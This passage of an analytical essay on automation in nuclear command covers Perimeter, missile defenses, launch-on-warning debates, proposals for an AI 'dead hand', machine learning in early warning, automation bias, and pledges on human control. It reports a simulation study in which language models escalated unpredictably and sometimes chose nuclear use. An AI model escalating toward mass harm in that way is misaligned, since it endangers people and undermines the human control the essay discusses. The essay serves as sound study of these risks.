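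Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders activated the system on ten false alarms over several decades, and that the stop order failed to get through once in every hundred attempts. The chance of at least one accidental launch would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

or almost 10 percent. Even a far more reliable stop order would have fallen short of the Soviet designers' asteroid-collision standard for unauthorized launches. The calculation assumes that the countdown alone could trigger the rockets. If the plan also required nuclear explosions, which the book does not mention in this context, a false alarm would have been much less dangerous.

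The idea of automatic retaliation came up again in 1985. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig 2006) reproduces part of an internal document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have switched the system on during a crisis and notified the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on Moscow. Podvig (2025) concludes that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the Soviet system never operated this way.

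According to a Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summary of reporting by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, Perimeter would bypass the normal chain of command and give the power to retaliate to one man in a hidden bunker. The transfer of launch authority would thus be automated, but a person would decide whether to launch. Popular accounts often call the system "Dead Hand" and describe it less carefully, as automatic.

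Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the crew had. They might have been free to weigh the situation and do nothing, or they might have had standing orders to fire whenever the three conditions held. Under such orders, the sensors and radio equipment would in practice have determined whether a launch happened, although the crew could still have disobeyed. Podvig writes that the crew's autonomy is unknown, but also that a launch would have required somebody to assess the overall situation. That requirement is hard to support without knowing more about the crew's autonomy.

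The 2001 book also suggests that a guaranteed-launch function may have been reserved for a heavily fortified underground command center that the Soviet Union had begun building at Yamantau Mountain, but this is a guess about an unfinished project. The evidence that Perimeter never worked automatically is reasonably good for the Soviet period, but it is of little use in judging any changes Russia has made since.

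### Nuclear-armed missile defenses

Missile defenses of the 1970s were designed to destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions. The American system, Safeguard, protected Minuteman silos in North Dakota. It became fully operational in October 1975, but the Army shut it down within months, after Congress turned against it. The Soviet A-35 defended Moscow from the 1970s until the A-135 replaced it in the 1990s.

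Safeguard used two kinds of interceptor. Spartan would explode above the atmosphere, hundreds of kilometers away. Sprint would meet any remaining warheads inside the atmosphere, after a flight of about 10 seconds. Waiting until then made the warheads easier to tell from decoys, which are lighter and slow down much more in air.

A rough calculation shows how little time this left. Suppose a warhead travels at 7 kilometers a second and comes in at 23 degrees to the horizontal, so that it loses about 2.7 kilometers of altitude every second. If the radar can separate it from the decoys at an altitude of 60 kilometers, and the interceptor must destroy it above 10 kilometers, the defense has

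(60 − 10) / 2.7 ≈ 18 seconds

Sprint's flight takes about 10 of the roughly 18 seconds available. That leaves eight seconds to identify the warhead, choose an interceptor and fire it, perhaps for dozens of warheads at once.

People therefore had to decide in advance, and in general terms, whether to fire. Officers released the interceptors for use under authority from the president. Computers then picked out the incoming warheads, assigned interceptors to them, launched and steered the interceptors, and sent the command to detonate. An officer could order the system to hold fire but could not review each shot.

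Spartan and the A-35's interceptors worked at longer range, so their crews had a few minutes, enough at least to confirm that an attack was under way. The A-135 added a short-range interceptor comparable to Sprint, with the same time limit. It is less clear what a Russian officer could still stop after releasing the weapons.

These systems came closer than Perimeter to letting a machine decide whether to set off a nuclear explosion. An officer had to choose each target for BOMARC, the earlier antiaircraft missile. With Sprint, the officer approved a category of target, and the computer determined whether a particular object belonged to it.

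Both governments probably accepted this because people could not have done the job, and because an interceptor fired by mistake would not have hit another country. A mistake could still have been serious, since a nuclear explosion overhead might have blinded the defender's own radars. In principle, a low explosion over Moscow might also have registered on the detectors that Perimeter used to confirm an attack, unless the equipment could tell an interceptor from an enemy warhead.

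### The American debate over launch on warning

In 1969, Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of missile defense suggested firing the Minuteman missiles on warning, before Soviet warheads could reach them, as a simpler way to save the force. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the White House wanted to dismiss this idea as "dangerous and irresponsible" because warning sensors gave so many false reports.

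Launching on warning also had supporters inside the government. In 1959, the MIT professor Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared warning could allow American missiles to launch before an attack destroyed them. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, later used the same argument to promote the MIDAS satellites. According to a witness, Robert McNamara was furious and told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough would survive.

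Supporters cared mainly about deterrence. If Soviet planners expected to hit empty silos, they would have less reason to attack. In 1970, Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, suggested that a president could respond to an attack by firing 200 to 300 Minutemen at military targets away from cities, though he said he was not recommending the policy. Harold Brown, who became defense secretary in 1977, wanted the United States to be able to launch on "unambiguous" warning, but not necessarily to adopt a doctrine of doing so.

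In 1975, analysts at RAND reached a similar position. They favored developing the capability so that no adversary could count on destroying the missiles in their silos, but advised against announcing it. They also argued that preserving the ICBMs did not justify relying on such a dangerous commitment.

Opponents of launch on warning focused on false alarms. During arms control talks with the Soviet Union in 1970, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should plan to fire missiles on the "possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had observed that new sensors would let a government launch its missiles before an enemy struck their silos. Paul Nitze, another member of the American delegation, said launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he thought the United States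 could be forced to adopt it if its silos came to look vulnerable.

The clearest exchange about who would give the launch order took place at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called launch on warning accident-prone and dangerous. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, suggested that officials could set up the command system so that missiles never launched without presidential authority.

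Kissinger's answer dealt with only part of the objection. Requiring the president's authority would prevent equipment or a junior officer from starting a war, but a president who believed a false alarm could still give an authorized order. Iklé continued to criticize the idea. On June 24, 1980, three weeks after a faulty chip had produced false reports of Soviet missiles, the *Washington Post* published his article "The Growing Risk of War by Accident".

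In the mid-1970s, the Air Force also considered publicly demonstrating that the United States could launch on warning, by firing a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to data from a warning satellite. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary, canceled the plan. The Archive suggests that he may have found it too controversial. The test was meant to show speed, and nothing in the Archive's description indicates that the satellite would have fired the missile without human involvement.

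None of the documents the Archive describes contains a proposal for a computer to order a launch. When officials discussed a launch without the president, they meant that another person would take over. The 1978 Pentagon study's idea of passing authority to a survivor raised constitutional questions. Blair told the Archive that military commanders who held authority in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack before using it. Some of the documents have long passages blacked out, so the absence of a proposal is suggestive but not conclusive.

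In 1968, SAC's planners called firing on warning politically unacceptable. The Archive's editors think they were probably worried about reducing the president's control. The objection had lapsed by October 1, 1979, when a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the American war plan. During the 1980s, planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles. Officials had accepted the haste that Iklé and Nitze warned about, but they still had a person make the decision.

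### Proposals for an American "dead hand"

Four decades later, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a War on the Rocks article, that a person might no longer be able to decide fast enough, because new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time available to a president. Both taught at institutions connected with the US Air Force. They cited hypersonic cruise missiles that might strike six minutes after launch, gliders that could maneuver to hide their targets, and cruise missiles that radar would struggle to detect.

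They discussed three conventional remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed an enemy was preparing to strike, or place its weapons close enough to give its adversaries equally little time. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces to carry out its choice.

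Lowther and McGiffin pointed out that this would be more ambitious than Perimeter, because the system would select a response based on its own assessment of the threat. A president would still have made a decision, but about a hypothetical attack and perhaps years earlier. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) reported the idea as giving AI control over the launch button.

Other parts of the article are more cautious. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI had often failed and that a system could not practice nuclear war the way a computer can practice the board game Go. They thought AI was perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a plan. They also wrote that they were more concerned about the shrinking time available than about which remedy the country chose. The article therefore moves between an automated recommendation and an automated decision, although only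 an automated decision would remove the president's deliberation.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply published the following month, disputed the premise. O'Brien argued that a hypersonic glider on a long flight is slower than an ordinary ICBM, so leaders would have more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could threaten ports but not bomber bases far inland. Cruise missiles fired by submarines near Washington were a real danger, but had been since the Cold War. He thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defenses.

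His point about gliders is only partly reassuring. Infrared satellites should detect the rocket that launches one, but a glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so it comes over a radar's horizon later. A president could have more time between the first alert and impact but less after radar confirms the attack.

O'Brien also doubted that a computer could handle the information it would receive. Go players can see every stone on the board, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and fighting might destroy satellites and communication lines before any nuclear attack began. An automated system would have to distinguish a lost sensor from the opening of an attack. O'Brien conceded that people would also struggle with that judgment, but he saw no evidence that a machine would do better.

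O'Brien thought software that quickly connected related pieces of intelligence would be invaluable, provided that it informed decisions and did not make them. In 1962, for example, American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

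To guard against sudden attack, he preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. He also mentioned the "letter of last resort", in which the British prime minister leaves written instructions for submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed. Like the 2019 proposal, the letter settles the response in advance, but a human commander would open it and judge whether the conditions for using it applied.

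For silo missiles, the steps from detection to getting clear take about 11 minutes, even with no time allowed for a briefing or a decision. Against a missile that arrives in six minutes, a computer that replaced only the president would still be five minutes late. To be fast enough, it would also have to replace most of the officers who assess the warning, check the order and turn the keys.

A computer would also be no help against a cruise missile that the sensors never detected. Lowther and McGiffin were right that a surprise attack on the leadership would be hard to answer in time. But ensuring retaliation doesn't require launching in the first six minutes, because submarines and surviving commanders can retaliate afterward.

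### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a possible case in which Russia invades a country such as Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. NATO might not believe the threat, since carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. Automation could make the threat more believable, because a computer would launch despite the risk of retaliation unless its programmers had designed it to take that risk into account.

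The reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automating a launch could have the same effect.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports surveys in Britain that compared nuclear threats to be carried out by people with threats to be carried out by AI. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a second version, which added an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon. Some were told that people would carry out the threat.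 Others were told that AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

The first survey sampled 800 members of the public in September 2023. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automated-system group, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent in the other group. Respondents also rated the automated system about 13 points more likely to fire by accident.

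The wording may have enlarged these differences, because it stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

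| Average answer from members of Parliament | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, people in control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to how likely the politicians thought a nuclear strike was, but it made them slightly less willing to defy Russia. Their willingness fell by 0.18 points on the scale, or about 9 percentage points when the answers were reduced to support or no support. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

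The 2026 article sums up the results by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This is fair for the first public survey but too strong for the politicians, whose views would matter more in a crisis. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it.

Respondents also had no reason to doubt that the system was real. An actual government would have to consider whether Russia had kept a hidden way to switch it off. Russia would find it hard to prove that it had not, and a leader who wanted the benefits of the threat without the risk would have a strong reason to bluff.

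Even so, the experiment points to an incentive that was mostly absent from the Cold War debate. Soviet officials apparently rejected Perimeter's automatic mode because they might be unable to stop it. For a government using automation to coerce others, that inability would make the threat more convincing. Belyakov's proposal to notify the adversary came close to this reasoning, although he wanted to deter an attack on the Soviet Union, not help it seize territory. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems and warn that they would make nuclear use more likely.

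### The reasons for stopping

Four reasons for keeping a person in charge recur in these cases, but the evidence for them varies.

| Reason | Where it appears | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | American objections to launch on warning | Government records, but about hurried human decisions |
| Loss of the power to stop | Perimeter's original automatic plan | A secondhand account, with no published Soviet decision |
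| Political authority | Kissinger's reply to Iklé | A meeting record for the principle, and inference for the motive |
| Other ways to retaliate | McNamara's preference for more and better protected missiles, and RAND's 1975 report | Government and research records in the United States, and inference for the Soviet Union |

The Soviet case is the only one in which a government had an automatic design and rejected it. The fear of being unable to stop the process is therefore the most direct explanation on record, though documentation is limited. Belyakov's document confirms that automatic retaliation had little support in 1985 but does not give the leaders' reasons. They may have shared the earlier fear, or thought that Perimeter with a human crew already solved the problem.

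As far as the released documents show, American officials never had to reject a comparable design. Their likely objections have to be inferred from their views on a milder step, launch on warning. Gerard Smith and Nitze did not trust warning sensors enough to have a president make a rushed decision based on them, so they are very unlikely to have accepted a launch without a president's decision. Kissinger and Brown were more comfortable with a fast launch, but Kissinger's insistence on presidential authority suggests that he would still have opposed an automatic one on that ground.

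Better technology would weaken some of the four reasons more than others. More accurate sensors would reduce false alarms, though nobody could test them against a real attack. They would not guarantee that a stop order got through, or settle whether a machine should hold a power that belongs to a head of government. The argument from alternatives depends on whether submarines can stay hidden and commanders can stay in contact with them. If a country lost confidence in both, automatic retaliation would look more attractive to its planners, regardless of how reliable the computer was.

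## Machine learning in warning, planning and decision support

As far as anyone outside government can tell, no country lets a computer order a nuclear launch. Current work on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the steps around a launch decision, such as sorting sensor data and protecting the command network. Most of it uses machine learning, in which software derives its rules from many examples. Programmers wrote the rules for older warning systems.

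US Strategic Command has openly sought this technology. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, wrote in a March 2025 statement to Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). He added that it needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms to make full use of AI, which suggests that the work was at an early stage. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernizing NC3 (Salem, *STRATCOM*).

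In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp wrote that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Nuclear work continued, they added, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3.

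This judgment is hard to check against budgets. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that modernizing nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years, but it gave no separate figure for AI.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, also from June 2026, draws on government documents and contracts to argue that the AI used against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Both accounts could be right, because a low-priority program can still advance, and intelligence software bought for conventional wars can influence how officials interpret a nuclear warning.

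### Five jobs for learned software

| Job | Older fixed rules | What learned software would do | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting detections | Apply set thresholds and compare stored missile signatures | Score many features together, using patterns from past examples | In development for the Space Force in 2024 |
| Combining data | Match reports that agree in time and position | Also find links among sensor data and other intelligence | Development plans announced in September 2026 |
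| Drafting options | Store prepared plans, which staff adapt | Draft new plans and simulate their results | A prototype for conventional campaigns |
| Informing leaders | Show counts and tracks in a set format | Summarize the evidence and answer questions | Proposed for nuclear use |
| Defending the network | Block known attacks and run set error checks | Flag departures from normal behavior | Work under way |

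Secrecy makes the last column incomplete, and a classified project could be further along.

The satellite computers described earlier compare a hot spot's brightness and movement with records of past launches. Programmers chose what to compare and how close a match had to be. A machine-learning filter would instead be trained on thousands of detections that analysts had labeled as missiles, fires or reflected sunlight. It would adjust its calculations until it separated them well. It could then reject a spot that passed every individual threshold but had a combination of brightness, flicker and motion typical of sunlight on cloud.

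Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The software is meant to reduce false tracks. Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. Warning satellites have done this for decades, so machine learning would mainly improve an existing check.

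SAGE combined radar reports by converting them to one set of coordinates and matching positions. Machine-learning software could also use photographs and written reports, which don't come as coordinates. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced plans to combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Such software might have connected the photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk* in time; American analysts did so only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But software that makes these connections does more than report what the sensors detected, because it also suggests what the data mean.

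The nearest public example of AI for drafting nuclear options is a system for planning conventional war. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reports that the Pentagon hired Scale AI to prototype Thunderforge, which combines large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with simulations and war games to help commanders plan campaigns. A similar tool for nuclear planning would add little once missiles are in the air, because the president would pick a prepared plan. It could matter more in a regional war, where drafting a new nuclear plan now takes hours or days.

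In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries through a simulated crisis. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced all of these models with far more capable ones, so the escalation rates are out of date. The experiment also let the models act, while a planning tool would draft options and leave the choice to an officer, who could reject a reckless option but might not notice that a milder one was missing.

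Software that informs leaders would have a similar influence. The displays of 1980 showed a number of missiles, and officers asked each other what the number meant. A written summary would already contain part of the answer. Cotton described the attraction in October 2024, saying that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He also called for "a human decision in the loop".

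Network defense involves the least judgment about an enemy's intentions. Older security software looks for known attacks. A learned detector models normal traffic and flags anything unusual, so it can catch a new kind of intrusion. Agahi describes related software that examines sensor readings for patterns that suggest a malfunction. This might have helped in June 1980, when the missile count on NORAD's circuit kept changing for no reason. But the fixed check that NORAD added afterward, a code calculated from each message, catches nearly every error of that type and is much easier to test. A learned detector is more useful against faults that nobody has anticipated.

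The detector could also cause problems in a war, because traffic on a nuclear network would look abnormal during a real attack, with links failing and rarely used stations coming on the air. If the detector could block messages by itself, it might stop a genuine launch order and weaken the "always" half of the always/never standard. Alerting an operator instead would avoid that risk, but the alert would take time to resolve.

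### How software can shape a decision it does not make

A president could keep sole authority over a launch and still depend on software for nearly everything known about the attack, so the president would receive any errors in that software as facts.

The first difficulty is scarce data. Engineers have many recordings of missile tests and space launches, but none of a nuclear attack. Suppose a filter correctly recognizes all *n* launches in a test. If each launch is an independent trial, the highest miss rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, comes from

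(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 200 launches, about as many as Russia said its EKS satellites had detected by 2019, *p* is 1.5 percent. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 launches without an error.

Even 3,000 successes would be evidence only about launches like those in the test. A real attack might involve new missiles, hundreds of simultaneous launches, or jamming. These conditions would affect many detections at once, so a filter that misclassified one missile might misclassify them all. Engineers can simulate such attacks, but they can include only the conditions they expect. In 1960, the Thule radar system reported echoes from the Moon as a missile attack, evidently because its designers had not anticipated them.

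Combining data can also turn separate errors into shared ones. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each have their own software, and each program mistakes a harmless object for a missile once in 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same object once in a million times. Now suppose that one learned model processes both sets of data, and that when it misreads the satellite's data it also misreads the radar's one time in ten. The chance of a double error becomes

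0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. The display would still show two sensors in agreement, and officers applying dual phenomenology might think they had the protection of a second, independent source. The chip that failed in June 1980 created a similar problem, because it changed the message after NORAD had combined the reports.

A display can also give officers more confidence than the evidence supports. A learned filter usually produces a score, which a screen might show as "98 percent missile". That number is reliable only if about 98 of every 100 objects with that score turn out to be missiles. Engineers can check this against routine launches but not against an unprecedented event, when officers would most need the number. A fluent written summary raises the same problem because it may leave out which sources were weak.

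Jacquelyn Schneider directs a crisis simulation program at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer. In Keating (2026), *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, she says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI worsens this problem by making it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

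### Experiments on deference to machines

Psychologists say people show automation bias when they follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, used a simulated cockpit to test whether people miss events that an automated aid fails to mention, and whether they follow its wrong recommendations. Students watched a set of gauges and responded to certain events. Half of them also had a computer aid that prompted them when an event occurred. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right. The aid made each kind of mistake at a few points in the experiment.

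The students had correct information in front of them throughout. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those working without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

The students had little training and nothing at stake, so the percentages would not apply to duty officers at NORAD. The experiment is still relevant because it tested the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers compared NORAD's display with direct sensor data. It suggests that a separate, reliable source is necessary but may not be enough, because people also have to look at it and believe it over the computer.

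Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Respondents made a first guess, received advice supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. Respondents were also influenced by whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

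This pattern is a reason to train officers in how the software fails, since a short introduction might leave them at the level of knowledge at which people trust it most. It also fits the case of Petrov, who knew the warning system's algorithms well and was willing to contradict it. A president who rarely practices for a nuclear crisis would probably lack that knowledge.

Reporting from the Gaza war suggests that people can also defer to AI outside the laboratory. Keating recounts a report in the Israeli magazine *+972* that, early in the war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets chosen by an AI system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The report does not show how much of this came from trust in the software and how much from pressure to approve targets quickly. Both could influence an officer during a nuclear alarm.

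Better software could worsen officers' tendency to defer to the warning system. Around 1980, American officers dealt with a possible threat about every four days, and nearly every case gave them practice in doubting the system. If a learned filter removed most of those alarms, officers would have less practice and more reason to trust the few that remained. Podvig raised a similar objection to improving Russia's sensors.

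### The false report about a Chinese ship

An American intelligence failure in the spring of 2026 involved several of these problems, although it did not concern nuclear command. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They wrote that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, and that it described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

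An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to rewrite the result in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary, finished analysis.

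The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the error. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its requests for comment. After the story appeared, US Central Command did not immediately answer a separate request, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The remark about a war is one source's opinion, and nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. The basic sequence of events is more certain because it doesn't depend on guessing China's response.

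Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN's account does not establish what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered or how carefully the analyst checked the answer. A careless analyst could have made the same mistake without AI. The second use of AI may be more important for nuclear warning, because it removed clues that might have made readers doubt the report. A rough note saying that a chatbot had interpreted a manifest would probably have prompted more questions than a polished report.

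Officials also had time to go back to the original intelligence, because interpreting a ship's cargo and sending forces to meet it takes much longer than the few minutes available to assess a missile warning. Nuclear warning systems, however, go through formal testing, and American officers have separate sensor displays to consult. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying information from AI. A false report of this kind could therefore bypass the warning system and enter a nuclear crisis as part of the political background that analysts use to judge whether an alarm is real.

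Software can also mislead people even when it processes its data correctly. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to data that was likely outdated in the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting and command system made by Palantir, though questions remain about Maven's role. The school was one of 1,000 targets that day. Palantir later changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations.

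### The case for using more AI

The false alarms are also the best argument for better software. A faulty chip, a test program and reflected sunlight all produced convincing warnings, and tired people had only minutes to assess them. Agahi argues that AI could help operators rule out false launches, recognize faulty sensors and process more data than analysts can manage in a crisis. Spending less time on obvious errors would let officers focus on ambiguous cases.

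This argument is strongest for software that checks warnings for signs of a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a real attack as doubtful, officers can still check the radars and the other satellites. A program that certifies an attack as genuine is more dangerous, because its mistakes make a launch more likely. The same filter could be used for either purpose, depending on what the display shows officers and what the rules require them to do next.

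How much decision time AI could add depends on which step it speeds up. A faster filter would save only seconds of the minute that satellites need to detect a launch. If software cut the three-minute preliminary assessment to one minute, the president would gain two minutes. Software could shorten the nine-minute wait for radar confirmation only if officials accepted its analysis of the satellite data in place of a second sensor, which would remove the protection of dual phenomenology.

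Warning before a launch could add hours or days to the time for a decision. AI might search satellite images and communications for signs that an adversary was preparing its missiles. Chambers and colleagues wanted to revive similar intelligence work so that discussions could start early.

A government could also treat such a warning as a reason to attack. Military planners use the term "left of launch" for action against missiles before they fly, because it falls to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, and says it came to include sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on launchers. The magazine argues that AI predictions could set off escalation in this way before anyone has given a launch order.

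False predictions of an attack are also harder to disprove than false reports of missiles in flight. If sensors wrongly report an ICBM, the error is plain within half an hour, when no missile arrives. But when software wrongly predicts that an enemy will fire next week, a week without an attack might mean either that the prediction was wrong or that the enemy postponed. Earlier warning therefore gives leaders more time to deliberate only if they are willing to wait and keep asking for evidence that could show the warning is mistaken.

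### Pledges and laws on human control

Governments have mostly responded to these risks by promising that people will stay in control.

| Commitment | Key words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 defense AI policy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Control of the weapons |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 joint paper | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information and execution |
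| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US defense authorization act for 2025, Section 1638 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Weapons, checks on orders, and execution |

The joint statement came from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, and was the first time China had publicly agreed to the principle with the United States. Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step". The statement rules out a computer that orders a launch, but would permit one that detected an attack, judged it genuine and recommended a plan to the president, as long as the president gave the order.

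Section 1638 is more detailed and, according to Hays, applies to how weapons systems function, to the validation of messages from command authorities, and to "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The launch crew's code check and key turns fit this description well. The wording does not mention warning sensors or attack assessment. It also states policy, using the word "should", and does not set a test that software must pass.

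The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment in a paper submitted to a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing" decisions as well as executing them. American policy from the same year has similar wording, and Cotton repeated it in 2025. But the three governments did not define which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough. An officer is involved whether they compare each AI assessment with the raw sensor data or approve it without checking.

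Russia had made no matching pledge when Biden and Xi announced theirs, though an American official had publicly urged Moscow and Beijing to make one that May. Russia's published nuclear policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. On paper, this has an effect similar to a promise of human control, but it assigns authority among people and does not address AI. It also does not specify how Perimeter would work if the president were dead.

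The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* lists detection, warning and attack characterization as one function of NC3, and planning as another. Most of the commitments in the table don't cover these functions, although AI is likely to be used for them first. Outsiders would struggle to verify a commitment that covered them, because a government could change the software behind a display without visibly changing its forces.

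### Fail-safe reviews and working safeguards

Some specialists want governments to examine the whole system instead of relying on a promise that a human will make the launch decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written by Isabelle Williams in September 2026, calls for AI-informed fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic study of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

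Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions of earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She also says that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expertise.

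A review would also have to cover AI outside the nuclear command system. AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, and Williams expects it to influence how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. The false report about the Chinese ship came from outside the nuclear command system, so a review limited to launch equipment would have missed its source.

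Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The history of false alarms suggests some possible safeguards. Command posts could keep direct displays of sensor data that no machine-learning software has processed, like those that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Intelligence reports could mark every conclusion that came from AI and identify the evidence behind it. Engineers could train separate software for satellites and radars on different data, so that one flaw would be less likely to affect both.

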